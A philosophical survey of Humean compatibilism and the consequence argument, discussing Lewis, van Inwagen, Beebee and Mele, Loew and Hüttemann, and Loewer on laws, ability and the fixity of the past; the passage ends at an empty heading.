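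Pruss (2010), in *Lewis on what we can do*, identifies a principle that Lewis has to deny: if I can do A, and B would be the case if I did, then I can make B happen. As it stands, the principle is false. Fred can go to the window at sunset, and if he did, the sun would be setting, but he cannot make it set. The example gives Lewis only limited support, though, because the sun would set anyway, whereas no law would be broken if Fred had his toast as usual.

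A closer comparison is a telephone that does not ring all evening. If Fred had answered it, someone would have rung, although his answering would not have made anyone ring. He was able to answer it in the sense that he was at home and knew how to pick up a receiver, but in another sense he was unable to, because nobody rang. Lewis needs the ability to skip breakfast to be more than the first kind of ability, and incompatibilists suspect that it is not.

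Lewis held a Humean view of laws, but he does not rely on it here. As Loew and Hüttemann point out, he argues from claims about counterfactuals that are meant to be plausible whatever laws are. Someone who thinks that laws govern events can also ask what would have happened if Fred had skipped breakfast, and answer that a slightly different law would have held. Lewis's later definition of ability does not mention Humean laws either. In *Outline of "Nihil Obstat"*, his notes from 2001, he starts from the common-sense fact that we often have a choice, and proposes that a person is able to do something if there is no obstacle to her doing it. An obstacle is something that would cause her not to do it, and that would not go away if things were slightly different.

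### Van Inwagen's reply

In his reply to Lewis, *Freedom to Break the Laws* (2004), van Inwagen denied that people in a deterministic world have even the weak ability, as Loew and Hüttemann report. Beebee says in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* that he claims anyone who acts freely in such a world must be able to perform miracles. The example of the silent telephone suggests why this view is appealing. Fred can't skip breakfast unless certain neurons fire, and the past and the laws rule out their firing. If he has no way to make them fire, he seems no more able to skip breakfast than to answer a telephone that isn't ringing.

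Beebee sides with Lewis on this point. The telephone comparison is also unfair in one way, because whether anyone rings depends on other people, while the neurons are part of Fred and may be part of how he makes up his mind. An incompatibilist would say that this does not help Fred if the neurons' firing was ruled out before he was born.

Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, restates the argument in terms of possible worlds, without using rule beta. He calls a world deterministic if no other world shares both its laws and its state at some moment. A "might-world" is one that might be actual if someone did something that he or she is able to do. Van Inwagen then assumes that:

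- every might-world has the same laws as the actual world;
- every might-world is in the same state as the actual world at some moment.

If the actual world is deterministic, it is the only might-world. Fred has toast in the actual world, so he is not able to do anything such that, if he did it, he might skip breakfast.

Van Inwagen calls both assumptions "substantive metaphysical theses" and does not think they follow from determinism or from the meanings of words. He defends the assumption about the past by appealing to Carl Ginet's principle that our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past. He leaves defending the assumption about laws for another occasion, although that is the one Lewis denied.

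The two sides seem to have reached a stalemate. If an incompatibilist simply asserts that nobody has the weak ability, Lewis can reply that this assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. But Lewis also needs a reason to accept the weak ability while rejecting the strong one, because insisting that Fred can skip breakfast only denies the conclusion.

### A bid at an auction

Beebee argues in *Local Miracle Compatibilism* that Lewis has no such reason. She imagines being at a house auction in a deterministic world. Someone has bid slightly more than her limit, the hammer is about to fall, and she decides not to raise her hand. According to Lewis, she was able to raise it, and if she had, a miracle would have occurred before her hand went up. But the miracle might have been her *decision* to raise it. Deciding is something she does, so if she was able to make that decision, she had the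 strong ability.

Whether an ordinary act breaks a law depends on what comes just before it, which Lewis's definition of a law-breaking event makes easy to overlook. He counts an event as law-breaking only if it could not happen in any world where our laws are true. A stone's flying faster than light is such an event. Deciding to bid is not, and neither is arriving at a pub. But someone who arrives at a pub out of thin air has certainly broken a law.

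A defender of Lewis might say that since the decision did not actually happen, something earlier must have been different for it to happen. Beebee answers that the same would be true of that earlier difference, and of the one before it, so no miracle could ever be the first. The defender might instead say that several possible worlds are equally close to ours, and that the decision is the miracle in only some of them. But Lewis allows that there may be no tie, and then the single closest world could be one in which the decision is the miracle.

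Beebee also considers Michael Smith's proposal that we are able to do whatever we do in worlds very similar to ours. This would explain why we cannot outrun light, but not why the agent could not make the miraculous decision. If her decision is the miracle in the closest world where she raises her hand, then she makes the decision in that same world, and the proposal implies that she is able to do both. Lewis's definition of ability in terms of obstacles seems to have the same problem. If she would have made the decision had a few neurons fired differently, then whatever prevents it would be absent if things were slightly different, so it does not count as an obstacle.

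Beebee traces the trouble to Lewis's attitude to laws. If laws are only regularities, it is easy to believe that Fred can do something that would require a law to be false, but hard to see why his acts could not make one false. If laws constrain what happens, it is easy to see why his acts cannot break them, but then they also rule out the neurons' firing. Neither view implies that laws limit human acts in a way that they do not limit other events. She concludes that compatibilists must either accept the premise about laws and, like Fischer, deny that freedom requires the ability to do otherwise, or admit that people in a deterministic world can break laws.

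This objection is strong against Lewis, who mocked the ability to break laws. It is weaker against compatibilism, because Beebee assumes that laws by their nature limit what anyone can do, so that whether people have this ability cannot be a matter of luck. A Humean may well reject that assumption. The "miracle" at the auction is only a decision that our laws and the earlier history rule out, and it breaks no law of the world where it happens. Making such a decision is much less impressive than bending spoons, but the Humean still has to explain why someone is able to make a decision that their laws and past rule out.

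In her later discussion, Beebee still thinks that Lewis's view of laws gives him no way to rule out miracles, and she proposes to solve this problem with a broadly conditional account of abilities. Moore's suggestion that a person can do something if he would do it on choosing to is one such account. Beebee says that incompatibilists tend to reject these accounts. One reason is Campbell's question of whether the person could have *chosen* otherwise.

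### Having the opportunity

Some incompatibilists think determinism threatens our opportunities, and that arguments about breaking laws miss this. A pianist on a desert island, for example, has the ability to play but no opportunity. In Christopher Franklin's No Opportunity argument, a person can do otherwise only if there is a possible world with the same past and the same laws in which she does so. If determinism is true, there is no such world. The argument does not depend on beta or on any claim about what would have happened. Michael Nelson grants that compatibilists can adequately answer the consequence argument by claiming that free agents can break laws, but he thinks a version of the No Opportunity argument survives this reply.

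Loew (2024), in *Doing Otherwise in a Deterministic World*, replies that Franklin's argument proves too much. If its premises were true, things unrelated to determinism would be obstacles to doing otherwise, including some that do not seem to be obstacles at all. A principle of this sort would go wrong if, for example, it required us to hold every truth fixed when we ask what Fred can do, including the truth about tomorrow's toast. Fred could then never do anything except what he does, even if determinism were false.

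Franklin holds fixed only the truths about the past and the laws, so he needs a reason for treating them differently from other truths, such as the truth about what Fred will eat for breakfast tomorrow. The obvious reason is that the past and the laws do not depend on what Fred does, whereas the truth about his breakfast does. The No Opportunity argument therefore avoids Lewis's distinction between the two abilities, but it still raises the question of whether laws are independent of our actions.

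When we say that someone who is silent can speak French, we hold only some facts about them fixed, and which facts those are varies with the conversation. Bondi Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, thinks that philosophers still underestimate a defence of compatibilism based on this point. According to this defence, free will requires a different kind of possibility of doing otherwise from the one that determinism rules out. An incompatibilist can still reply, as Campbell does, that responsibility requires the kind that determinism rules out.

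In *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024) propose holding less fixed. They start from Christian List's view that a person's future can be open at the level of psychology even if physics is deterministic. Suppose a woman is deciding between tea and coffee. Several slightly different brain states could underlie the same deliberation. The laws lead from one of these states to tea and from another to coffee.

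Sekatskaya and Gebharter argue that this does not by itself give her a choice. Her brain is in only one of these states, and the physical past and the laws settle which one. If that state leads to tea, she will have tea as long as we hold the physical past and the laws fixed. They therefore replace the usual principle with a weaker one they call Supervenient Fixity, which holds fixed only the laws and the *agential* past. The agential past includes everything about her and her surroundings that would appear in our best theory of human agency, but not the underlying physical details. On this view she could have had coffee, because in some possible worlds with the same laws she has exactly the same thoughts and desires up to the moment of choice and then has coffee.

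They do not count every such possibility as a free choice. A third state of her brain might lead her hand to pick up a glass of vodka, perhaps because a neuroscientist is interfering with her motor cortex. This would not be free, because she was not considering vodka and the movement would not come from her deliberation.

The proposal rejects line 4 of van Inwagen's derivation, not line 6, so compatibilists who are willing to let the past vary need no particular theory of laws. If her laws are the same and she has coffee, the physical world must have been at least slightly different at every earlier moment, including those before her birth. Had it been exactly the same at any of them, the laws would have led to tea. An incompatibilist will say that she has no more choice about these microscopic details than about the rest of the remote past. Sekatskaya and Gebharter also admit that nothing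 in her thoughts or character settles beforehand whether she has tea or coffee. They regard this as a necessary drawback of having alternatives with the same agential past, and libertarians such as Robert Kane accept it too.

### What line 6 needs

For anyone who accepts that the past is fixed, the argument depends on line 6. Line 1 requires only that P and L together entail T, which they do if determinism is true on the best-system account. Alpha and beta are rules about choice and do not mention laws of nature. So even someone who thinks that laws only describe what happens can accept the first five lines. Those lines show that no one has a choice about the conditional that if the laws are true, Fred has toast.

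Line 6 adds that no one has a choice about whether the laws are true. An incompatibilist cannot support this just by pointing out that they are true, since it is also true that Fred will have toast, and almost nobody thinks that this alone deprives him of a choice. The generality of the laws is not enough either, since "No moa lives longer than twelve years" is also general, and a hunter could have made it false by missing his shot. The incompatibilist needs a reason to think that L would still be true if Fred did any of the things he is able to do, and that reason must not already assume that he is unable to skip breakfast.

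Necessitarians have such a reason. Some hold that laws follow from the natures of things, so that nothing could be an electron, for example, without behaving as electrons do. Merlussi (2017), in *Laws of Nature and Free Will*, argues that on this kind of view the laws are in no sense up to us. If the laws are strictly necessary, line 6 follows from rule alpha. Others, like Armstrong, think that the laws could have been different but that they govern what happens and do not depend on it. The laws then govern Fred's breakfast, which cannot help determine what they are.

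On a Humean account, L is part of the best summary of a mosaic that includes Fred's breakfast. Humean compatibilists conclude that the laws are partly up to us and that line 6 is false. A Humean who accepts line 6 has to explain why Fred has no choice about a summary that is true partly because of what he eats.

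## Whether laws that depend on what we do leave us free to do otherwise

Humean compatibilists reject line 6 of the consequence argument, the claim that the laws are fixed, because they think laws are regularities and so depend partly on what we do. David Lewis rejected it too, but he relied on a theory of counterfactuals rather than a view of what laws are. Norman Swartz had already concluded that we choose some of the laws, but he counted far too many truths as laws. Two later versions of the view avoid this mistake.

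### Reading the laws at the end of the world

Beebee and Mele imagine that the physical world has ended. Sam, a scribe, has listed everything that ever happened, and Pat, an expert on patterns, looks for generalisations that were always true. She finds that some of them, together with a description of the world soon after the Big Bang, entail every later event on Sam's list. Pat is a Humean, so she concludes that these generalisations were the laws and that the world was deterministic. She also thinks the world could have turned out differently. Sam's list might have begun exactly the same way and diverged after a week or a million years. The world would then have had different laws, and perhaps no deterministic ones.

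If laws were necessary connections, as David Armstrong thought, Pat would not have to wait so long, because she could infer that every later F would be a G as soon as Sam recorded that being F necessitates being G. On the Humean view, nothing Sam has written by noon guarantees that the patterns will last until one o'clock.

On Pat's view, the future helps to determine the laws. Beebee and Mele argue that she can still be a determinist, because "determine" is ambiguous. Future events help to *make* the laws true, which is compatible with determinism, since determinism is only the claim that the past and the laws *entail* the future.

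Suppose that the past and the laws entail that Fred will have toast tomorrow. On the Humean view, this entailment presupposes that he will, because the laws describe tomorrow along with every other day. The mere truth that he will have toast does not stop him from skipping it, and Beebee and Mele argue that the laws do not stop him either, because they are truths of the same sort.

They also argue from possible worlds. To find out whether Fred can skip breakfast, we look for a possible world in which he does. They agree with Peter van Inwagen that this world must have the same past as ours, but Pat sees no reason why it must also have the same laws, as he requires. It seems peculiar to her that she would have to wait for the end of the world and work out the laws before she could decide what Fred had been able to do that morning. Without this requirement, there are many worlds with our past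 in which Fred skips breakfast.

Beebee and Mele therefore reverse the consequence argument. They argue that it is up to Fred whether he skips breakfast, and the distant past is not up to him, so the laws must be. They mean that the laws would have been slightly different if he had skipped breakfast, not that he can break a law. They add that not every Humean has to agree, because a Humean who is also a fatalist thinks that nothing about the future is up to us, and will accept line 6 for that reason.

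They say that on this view the laws are not fixed until the world ends, which may suggest that the future does not exist yet. But if future events are just as real as past ones, all the facts that make up the laws are already part of reality, and there may be nothing left for Fred to settle. A Humean could answer that reality grows as time passes, but *The Growing-Block* (2016) argues that this theory of time is incompatible with the Humean view.

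Beebee and Mele try not to rely on any theory of time. They allow that statements of law may be true at all times, but point out that "Fred eats toast on January 1, 2003" may be too, and that this does not stop Fred from eating cake that day. If so, the story about Sam and Pat is only an illustration, and Beebee and Mele's case depends on whether laws are like ordinary truths about the future.

### Faster than light

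If we hold only the past fixed, Fred can do much more than skip breakfast. He can move his arm faster than light or jump over Manchester Town Hall, because each of these happens in some possible world with exactly our past. Lewis had denied that anyone has such powers, but Beebee and Mele accept that Fred is able to do these things in the same sense that he is able to eat cake. They think this result is harmless because "able" has other senses too.

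They illustrate this with Rocky and Emmy, who have each built a miniature rocket to clear the Town Hall. A judge examines both rockets and decides that only Rocky's can do it. An accident then destroys both. If we hold fixed the past and the laws of a deterministic world, neither rocket can clear the roof, since neither ever takes off. If we hold fixed only the past, both can. But the judge meant that Rocky's rocket would clear the roof if someone launched it there, and Emmy's would not.

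Beebee and Mele distinguish two abilities in people in much the same way:

- A person has the *bare possibility* of doing something if her doing it is consistent with the past and the laws of logic.
- She is *b-able* to do something straight away if she has the bare possibility of deciding to do it straight away, and would do it if she so decided.

To test whether someone would do something if she decided to, we consider the closest world where she decides to do it, keeping the laws of her actual world as far as possible. Suppose Fred is sitting at the table with his hands in his lap. In the closest world where he decides to raise an arm, one small "miracle" in Lewis's sense occurs just before he decides, and his arm goes up. If he decides to move it faster than light, the decision again requires one small miracle, but the movement would require another. So in the closest world where he decides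 this, he tries and fails. Fred is therefore b-able to raise his arm, but not to move it faster than light.

The second half of this definition is close to G. E. Moore's conditional reading of "could have acted otherwise", which a necessitarian can also accept. Only the first half requires Humean laws. It is meant to answer C. A. Campbell's question of whether the person could have *chosen* otherwise given the same past.

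But the definition of b-ability makes choosing otherwise too easy. Keith Lehrer describes a man who cannot bring himself to take a red sweet. His aversion does not make it logically impossible for him to decide to take one, and he would take one if he decided to. He is therefore b-able to take a sweet, although he seems to be a clear case of someone who can't. Beebee and Mele mention that what it means to decide may narrow the definition, since perhaps nobody can decide to do something she is convinced she cannot do or sees no reason to do. That helps only if the man has such a conviction, and he may think that he could take a sweet at any time. Beebee and Mele leave open whether b-ability is enough for acting freely. A Humean could, like other compatibilists, also require that a person's choices respond to her reasons.

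### Barney and his neighbour's cake

Libertarians have long faced a problem about luck. Van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, imagines a thief who decides not to rob a poor-box. God returns the world thousands of times to the moment before the decision, and in about half of the replays the thief takes the money. Beebee and Mele point out that a tiny roulette wheel in the thief's brain would produce the same results. If he is not responsible for where the ball lands, it is hard to see how he can be responsible for what he decides.

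Humean compatibilists require that a free choice could have gone differently given the same past. If Barney decides to steal his neighbour's cake, they say he could have done otherwise because in another possible world, exactly like ours until that moment, he decides to go bowling. But his character, powers and reasoning are the same in both worlds, so nothing about him seems to explain why he decides differently. Other compatibilists normally avoid this problem because they don't require free choices to be open in this way. A Humean might reply that the two worlds' different laws explain the different decisions. But if the laws differ because Barney's decisions differ, they can hardly explain those decisions. Beebee and Mele say that this "smacks of unacceptable bootstrapping", though they don't rule out an answer.

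They contrast this luck at the time of decision with the remote luck that is a problem for other compatibilists, whose agents cannot control the events before their birth that led to their choices.

The comparison with libertarians may be a little unfair. In van Inwagen's replays, the thief decides differently under the same laws, so neither decision regularly follows his reasons. In Barney's deterministic world, anyone in exactly his state decides as he does, and a regularity theorist can say that this pattern connects his reasons with the theft. He goes bowling only in worlds where the pattern fails. But if the pattern is what makes the theft Barney's own doing rather than luck, it is odd to set it aside when we ask what else he could have done.

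### The cancelled flight

Loew and Hüttemann also defend Humean compatibilism, but they think both of Beebee and Mele's arguments for it fail. In their example, Fred is in a taxi to the airport. He will reach his conference in time only if his flight leaves on schedule, since every other way of getting there is too slow. Determinism is false in the example, and nothing has yet settled whether the plane will leave. The airline will cancel the flight, and Fred can do nothing about it. A fact about the future therefore makes him unable to get to the conference in time.

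The truth that Fred will have toast does not limit him, because it depends on what he decides, but the truth that the airline will cancel his flight to a conference does limit him, because it doesn't depend on what he decides. Before concluding that laws leave Fred free, we need to know whether they depend on his decisions in the way the truth about the toast does. According to Loew and Hüttemann, Beebee and Mele only assume that they do, when they had to prove it. One could argue that the cancellation deprives Fred only of the opportunity to reach the conference, not the ability, but it is still not up to him whether he gets there.

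The other argument was that it would be peculiar if Fred's abilities today depended on what happens by the end of the world. Loew and Hüttemann reply that Humeans already accept this kind of dependence in other cases. On Lewis's theory, whether one event causes another depends on the laws, and so partly on the future. So does whether a vase is breakable. Someone who accepts this has little reason to find it peculiar that Fred's abilities also depend partly on the future.

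### Three situations and three raised hands

To replace these arguments, Loew and Hüttemann try to show directly that the laws depend on what we do. They use the idea of *grounds*, the facts in virtue of which another fact holds. A ground makes a difference if the other grounds would not be enough on their own. Suppose a committee elects its chair by a show of hands and you vote for the winner. If she wins by five votes to four, your vote makes a difference, because without it she would have only four. If she wins by six to three, it does not, because the other five votes are enough.

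They call something "up to us" if we are able to make it false that it is so. The argument has two premises:

1. If one fact is up to us and is a difference-making ground of another, the other is up to us too.
2. Our actions are among the difference-making grounds of deterministic laws.

*Therefore, if our actions are up to us, deterministic laws are up to us.*

The election illustrates the first premise. If it is up to you whether you raise your hand, and the candidate wins by one vote, it is up to you whether she wins.

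For the second premise, Loew and Hüttemann imagine a very simple law, L: whenever a situation of type S occurs, you raise your hand a certain time later. In the whole history of the world there are three such situations, S1, S2 and S3, followed by three hand-raisings, H1, H2 and H3. On the Humean view, L is true in virtue of these facts:

- S1, S2 and S3 occur.
- H1, H2 and H3 follow them.
- No other situation of type S ever occurs.

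If H2 did not occur and everything else stayed as it was, S2 would still occur, but you would not raise your hand after it, so L would be false. H2 therefore makes a difference to whether L is true, as do H1 and H3.

Someone may object that we normally hold the laws fixed when we ask what would have happened. If we keep L and suppose that H2 did not occur, S2 cannot have occurred either. L is then still true, but it has only two instances instead of three, S1 followed by H1 and S3 followed by H3. Loew and Hüttemann answer that if we always hold the laws fixed, we can never find anything that makes a difference to them. To discover what makes L true, we have to suppose that S2 occurred without H2, even though L connects them.

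This seems the right way to find out what a generalisation depends on, but it does not show that you were *able* to keep your hand down after S2. An incompatibilist can agree that H2 helps to make L true and still deny that you could have done anything else.

The laws of physics are about particles rather than hands, so Loew and Hüttemann add that if a fact is up to us, so is at least one of its grounds. Your hand is up because a great many particles are in certain places. If you can keep it down, you can make it false that they are all in those places, and their being there is one of the facts that make the laws true. Because a single exception makes a generalisation false however many instances it has, this fills a gap in Swartz's account, which seemed to give us some control only over laws with a single human instance.

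Necessitarians can accept the first premise, but they reject the second. Armstrong would say that you raise your hand because S necessitates it, and that your raising it does not help to make the law what it is.

The conclusion is only that if our actions are up to us, the laws are too. It leaves open whether anyone can do otherwise, but it is enough to cause trouble for the consequence argument. Suppose van Inwagen tells a Humean that the laws are not up to anyone. From this and the two premises, she can infer that none of the actions covered by deterministic laws is up to anyone, without mentioning the remote past. For her, line 6 already contains the conclusion of the consequence argument, so she will accept that line only if she already thinks that determinism takes away free will.

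The same conditional can be used against her. Someone who is more certain that laws are not up to us than that we can do otherwise may accept both premises and conclude that in a deterministic Humean world nothing we do is up to us. But she would have to say why she is so certain. If her reason is that laws govern what happens, she is no longer a Humean. If her reason is that nobody can travel faster than light, she has picked an act that nobody could perform anyway, which has no bearing on whether we can do something ordinary like skip breakfast.

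### Radical freedom

If laws depend on what we do, it is hard to see how they could limit what we do. Yet it is natural to think that nobody can outrun light *because* a law of nature excludes it. Loew and Hüttemann reply first that their argument gives no reason to think we can outrun light. They claim only that if we had some other reason to think so, the laws would not count against it.

They also think a Humean can say that laws limit us. Humeans must explain this limit by the fact that laws belong to the simplest and most informative summary of events. A law can be partly up to us and still belong to this summary, but it could not be up to us if it limited us by being necessary.

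Loew and Hüttemann admit that this leaves open why a generalisation should limit anyone just because it belongs to the best summary, a serious question that they credit John Perry with pressing. We could stipulate that people can do only what they do in worlds with the same laws as ours, but we could just as well choose worlds with the same number of elephants, so the stipulation doesn't explain what is special about laws. They regard this as a difficulty for all Humeans, whatever their views on free will.

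McClure (2011), in *Compatibilism*, reports that Perry thought a "weak theory of laws" like Hume's would answer the incompatibilist, but did not believe such a theory, because he thinks we can see causation happening around us. He preferred a "weak theory of ability", which a necessitarian can also accept. On this theory, a person can do whatever is in her repertoire of actions, whether or not she wants to. For example, you can jam a pen up your nose, although you almost certainly won't, but someone who cannot move his arms can't.

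Hüttemann (2021), in *The Problem of Radical Freedom*, is more pessimistic than in his paper with Loew. He compares two cases:

- A father is reading a newspaper beside his four-year-old son. The boy trips over a stone and hurts himself, and the father goes on reading.
- The father is halfway down a long playground slide when the boy trips, and he goes on sliding.

We blame the father for continuing to read, but not for continuing down the slide. A necessitarian can explain why we excuse him on the slide, since his position and the law of gravity make it necessary that he keeps sliding. But in a deterministic world, the past and the laws make it equally necessary that he keeps reading. The Humean has the opposite problem. She can say that no law forces the father to keep reading, but on her view no law forces him to keep sliding either. Hüttemann calls this the problem of radical freedom.

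A Humean can introduce a weaker kind of necessity, defined by the best summary of events, and say that the father on the slide is unable, in this weaker sense, to stop. Hüttemann replies that she must decide which sense of "able" matters for blame. If that sense ignores the laws, the father is to blame on the slide. If it respects them, he may be excused by the consequence argument even when he reads the newspaper. Using one sense for the newspaper and the other for the slide would be arbitrary. Hüttemann concludes that the Humean has no distinctive advantage over the necessitarian.

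I think this is too quick, because b-ability gives the right answer in both cases. If the father decided to put down the newspaper, he would put it down, but if he decided to stop halfway down the slide, he would keep sliding. Hüttemann considers b-ability and says that the details of its definition do not matter, but it matters that the father needs only the bare possibility of *deciding* to stop reading in order to be b-able to stop. A Humean can grant him that possibility in a deterministic world, but Armstrong cannot.

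The Humean still has to defend using the laws in two different ways. She ignores them when she asks whether the father can decide to stop, but keeps them as far as possible when she asks what would happen if he did. Yet his decision presumably involves events in his brain, and the same laws describe those events and his descent. She might reply that a person's control consists in what follows from his decisions, not in what leads to them. But this is a claim about agency, and a compatibilist who believes in governing laws can make it too.

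### Whether a summary can explain what it summarises

Tim Maudlin objects that if the laws are what they are because of the mosaic, we cannot use them to explain why the mosaic is as it is. If he is right and real laws do explain events, then the Humean view is false and Humean compatibilism has no bearing on our own freedom.

In *A new circularity in explanations by Humean laws of nature*, Lange (2023) uses the example of a flame that burns yellow because someone has put sodium salt in it. The law that all such flames burn yellow explains this flame's colour. But on the best-system account, the fact that this flame burns yellow is one of the facts that make the generalisation a law, so it seems to help explain itself.

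Barry Loewer replied that "explain" has two senses here. The flame explains the law metaphysically, by helping to make it a law, whereas the law explains the flame scientifically. Lange had argued in 2013 that the two kinds of explanation can be joined in a chain. Harjit Bhogal and Callum Duguid denied this. They think we explain an event scientifically by fitting it into a pattern that covers many others. If we break the pattern into its separate instances, we lose the unity that made it an explanation.

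Lange's newer argument uses only metaphysical explanation:

1. The flame's burning yellow helps to make the generalisation a law.
2. Its being a law gives the generalisation its power to explain why the flame burns yellow.
3. So the flame's burning yellow helps to give the generalisation its power to explain why the flame burns yellow.

Lange finds it viciously circular for an event to help give its own explanation the power to explain. Another yellow flame is consistent with the generalisation, but it also gives the generalisation one more event to cover, and so helps it qualify for the best system instead of being true by accident. This objection is more specific than the point that nothing can explain a yellow flame unless the flame is yellow, which seems harmless.

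A Humean can accept the conclusion and deny that the circle is vicious. On her view, an event only belongs to the pattern that the law describes, and does not depend on the law even though the law explains it. Lange answers that this no longer looks like explanation, but he concedes that he has no conclusive argument. Dan Marshall (2015), in *Humean laws and explanation*, also defends the Humean, but rejects the reply that distinguishes scientific from metaphysical explanation. He argues instead that the objection confuses two types of fact, only one of which Humeans should count as laws.

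Lange also notes that a single flame may not affect whether the generalisation is a *law*, since there may be many other flames. This does not undermine Loew and Hüttemann's argument, which requires only that a single act affect whether the generalisation is *true*.

Some Humeans accept a thin notion of explanation. Duguid, whom Lange quotes, writes that "Humean laws are not responsible for anything!" The laws are then not responsible for Fred's breakfast, which seems to favor his freedom. But we also want to say that he had toast because he was hungry and likes it. If his reasons explain his breakfast only by fitting it into a pattern, the state of the world a century ago explains it in the same way, since it also belongs to a pattern that ends in toast. A Humean who wants Fred's reasons to have a special role must say what distinguishes the two patterns.

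### The regularities so far

An incompatibilist might also try to make the consequence argument work on a Humean view of laws. In *So-Far Incompatibilism and the So-Far Consequence Argument*, Hetherington (2006) grants Beebee and Mele that laws depending partly on future events do not limit us now. But he thinks that what he calls the *so-far laws* might. These are the generalisations that, at any given moment, would be the laws if the world ended then. They concern only what has already happened, so nobody can do anything about them now.

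He then replaces the laws in van Inwagen's derivation with the so-far laws. "So-far determinism" is the claim that the so-far laws and the past entail whatever a person does next. If it is true, and if neither the past nor the so-far laws are up to us, then what we do next is not up to us either. Beebee and Mele's reply does not apply, because Fred's breakfast tomorrow does not help make tonight's so-far laws true.

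The trouble is that so-far determinism seems to be false. Suppose that until tonight, whenever Fred has woken up in a certain state, he has had toast. We can read this generalisation in two ways:

- *Up to now, whenever Fred has woken up in that state, he has had toast.* This is about the past, and he can do nothing about it. But even if he wakes up in that state tomorrow, it does not follow that he will have toast.
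- *Whenever Fred wakes up in that state, at any time, he has toast.* With his state tomorrow, this does entail that he will have toast. But it is now partly about tomorrow, and a Humean can say that it is up to him whether it is true.

By tonight it is fixed that the unrestricted generalisation fits everything that has happened so far, but not that it is true. The argument requires a generalisation that is both fixed and strong enough to entail the next act, and on a Humean view no such generalisation exists.

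Hetherington concedes in a footnote that so-far laws do not entail what happens next. He takes this as another argument against Humean compatibilism, because it makes so-far determinism false. But Humean compatibilism says that free will is compatible with ordinary determinism, and he accepts that neither kind of determinism entails the other. In Pat's world, ordinary determinism is true even though so-far determinism is false on every morning of Fred's life.

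### How much the incompatibilist has lost

Humean compatibilists show that anyone who gives up necessitarianism needs another reason to accept the premise in line 6. Fatalism would be one, but few incompatibilists are fatalists, and without governing laws they have no obvious way to defend the premise.

That makes the consequence argument much weaker against Humeans but does not refute incompatibilism. A necessitarian has no reason to give up line 6, and Humean compatibilists do not try to prove that laws are only regularities. Incompatibilists also have other arguments. The one about the opportunity to do otherwise requires us to hold the laws fixed when we decide what opportunities Fred has. If the only reason to hold them fixed is that they do not depend on him, a Humean has already rejected that reason. But an incompatibilist could say instead that responsibility requires a choice that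 earlier events and laws do not entail, and that claim does not rely on the laws being independent of him.

Humean compatibilists also need a positive reason to think that Fred can skip breakfast. Loew and Hüttemann don't argue for one, but rely on whatever makes us believe that our actions are up to us. Beebee and Mele offer only the possibility of deciding differently, which the man with the red sweets has too. Fred differs from that man in how his choices respond to reasons, and a compatibilist can describe this difference on any view of what laws are. The Humean view removes one obstacle to saying that Fred could have chosen otherwise, but it leaves unexplained most of what his ability to do so consists in.

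Neither pair of authors disputes that the past is fixed. Beebee and Mele therefore face a problem with luck, because Barney the thief and Barney the bowler must have exactly the same history until the moment they decide.

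## Whether the past could depend on what we do

A compatibilist can explain why Barney the thief and Barney the bowler decide differently by letting the past vary instead of the laws. If Barney had gone bowling instead of stealing, the laws would have been the same, but the world before his decision would have been slightly different. If the laws also let us work out the past from the present, that difference would go all the way back to the Big Bang.

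*Freedom and the Fixity of the Past* (2012) discusses the principle that nobody can now do anything that would require the past to have gone differently. It seems obvious that Fred cannot, by skipping breakfast, bring it about that the universe began differently. Some compatibilists think the idea that he could seems absurd only because we imagine the wrong sort of difference.

### A different past with the same history

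In *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus*, Loewer (2020) thinks Lewis's diagnosis of the consequence argument was broadly right but his theory of counterfactuals was defective. Loewer bases his own theory on statistical mechanics, which explains how large things behave by the probable behaviour of their particles.

The large-scale state of Fred's kitchen includes the temperature of his coffee, the position of the toaster and the writing on the calendar. The exact state also includes the position and velocity of every particle. A vast number of exact states share the same large-scale state, so nobody could tell by looking which exact state the kitchen was in.

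Loewer and David Albert combine three things into a package they call the Mentaculus:

1. The laws of motion for particles, which may be deterministic.
2. The *Past Hypothesis*, which says that the universe began in a certain large-scale state of very low entropy. Entropy measures, roughly, how many exact states share a large-scale state. Milk lying separately in a cup of coffee has lower entropy than the same milk stirred in.
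3. A probability distribution over the exact initial states that fit the Past Hypothesis.

The second part, that the universe began with very low entropy, is needed because the laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time. Suppose we find a half-melted ice cube in a glass. From the laws of motion and the probabilities alone, we would have to conclude that it probably formed by chance out of warm water. We could not trust photographs or memories either. If we add this low-entropy beginning, the ice cube was probably larger an hour ago, a photograph probably shows something that happened, and the past we remember is, in general, highly probable.

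Loewer and Albert count all three parts as laws. *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis* (2018) explains that a Humean might agree because the second and third parts make the best system much more informative and only a little more complicated. It also objects that the Past Hypothesis is still a placeholder, because physicists have not yet said exactly what the initial large-scale state was.

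To find out what would have happened if Fred had decided at eight o'clock to skip breakfast, Loewer keeps the Mentaculus and the large-scale state of the world at eight, apart from the decision itself. He lets the microscopic details vary in any way that fits. If M is that large-scale state, d is a decision and B is any other event, then:

*If Fred had decided d, the probability of B would have been the probability of B given M and d.*

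Demarest notes that much of our ordinary reasoning about what would have happened is similar, since we imagine changing some particular details while keeping the laws the same.

Suppose, for illustration, that a million equally probable exact states fit both M and the Past Hypothesis. Fred decides to have toast in 900,000 of them and to skip it in the other 100,000. He in fact decides to have toast, so the actual state is in the larger group. If he had decided to skip it, the actual state would have been in the smaller group.

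We can now use the laws of motion to trace every state forwards and backwards. By nine o'clock the groups differ visibly, because one has crumbs on the plate and the other doesn't. Their pasts show almost no visible difference. M includes every calendar, photograph and ruin, and the Past Hypothesis makes these records reliable, so in nearly all the states of both groups Fred had the same childhood and the Normans won at Hastings. The pasts differ in details such as the exact paths of molecules in the air.

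*Strong Determinism* (Chen 2022) sets out two premises that the consequence argument requires: that we have no influence over the past, and that we have none over the laws. You have influence over the past if two decisions are possible for you, and the past would have been one way if you had made the first and an incompatible way if you had made the second. Influence over the laws is defined the same way. Loewer replies that we have no influence over the laws but do influence the past, though only its microscopic details.

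This reply does not depend on a Humean view of laws. Someone who thinks that laws govern events can also keep the laws fixed and let the initial state vary, and Chen points out that such a person may count the Past Hypothesis as a law. The reply also gives Barney's two decisions different histories, so each can follow from what came before under the same laws. But if the histories differ only in the paths of some molecules, and not in Barney's reasons, which decision he makes may still seem a matter of luck.

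### Influence that nobody can use

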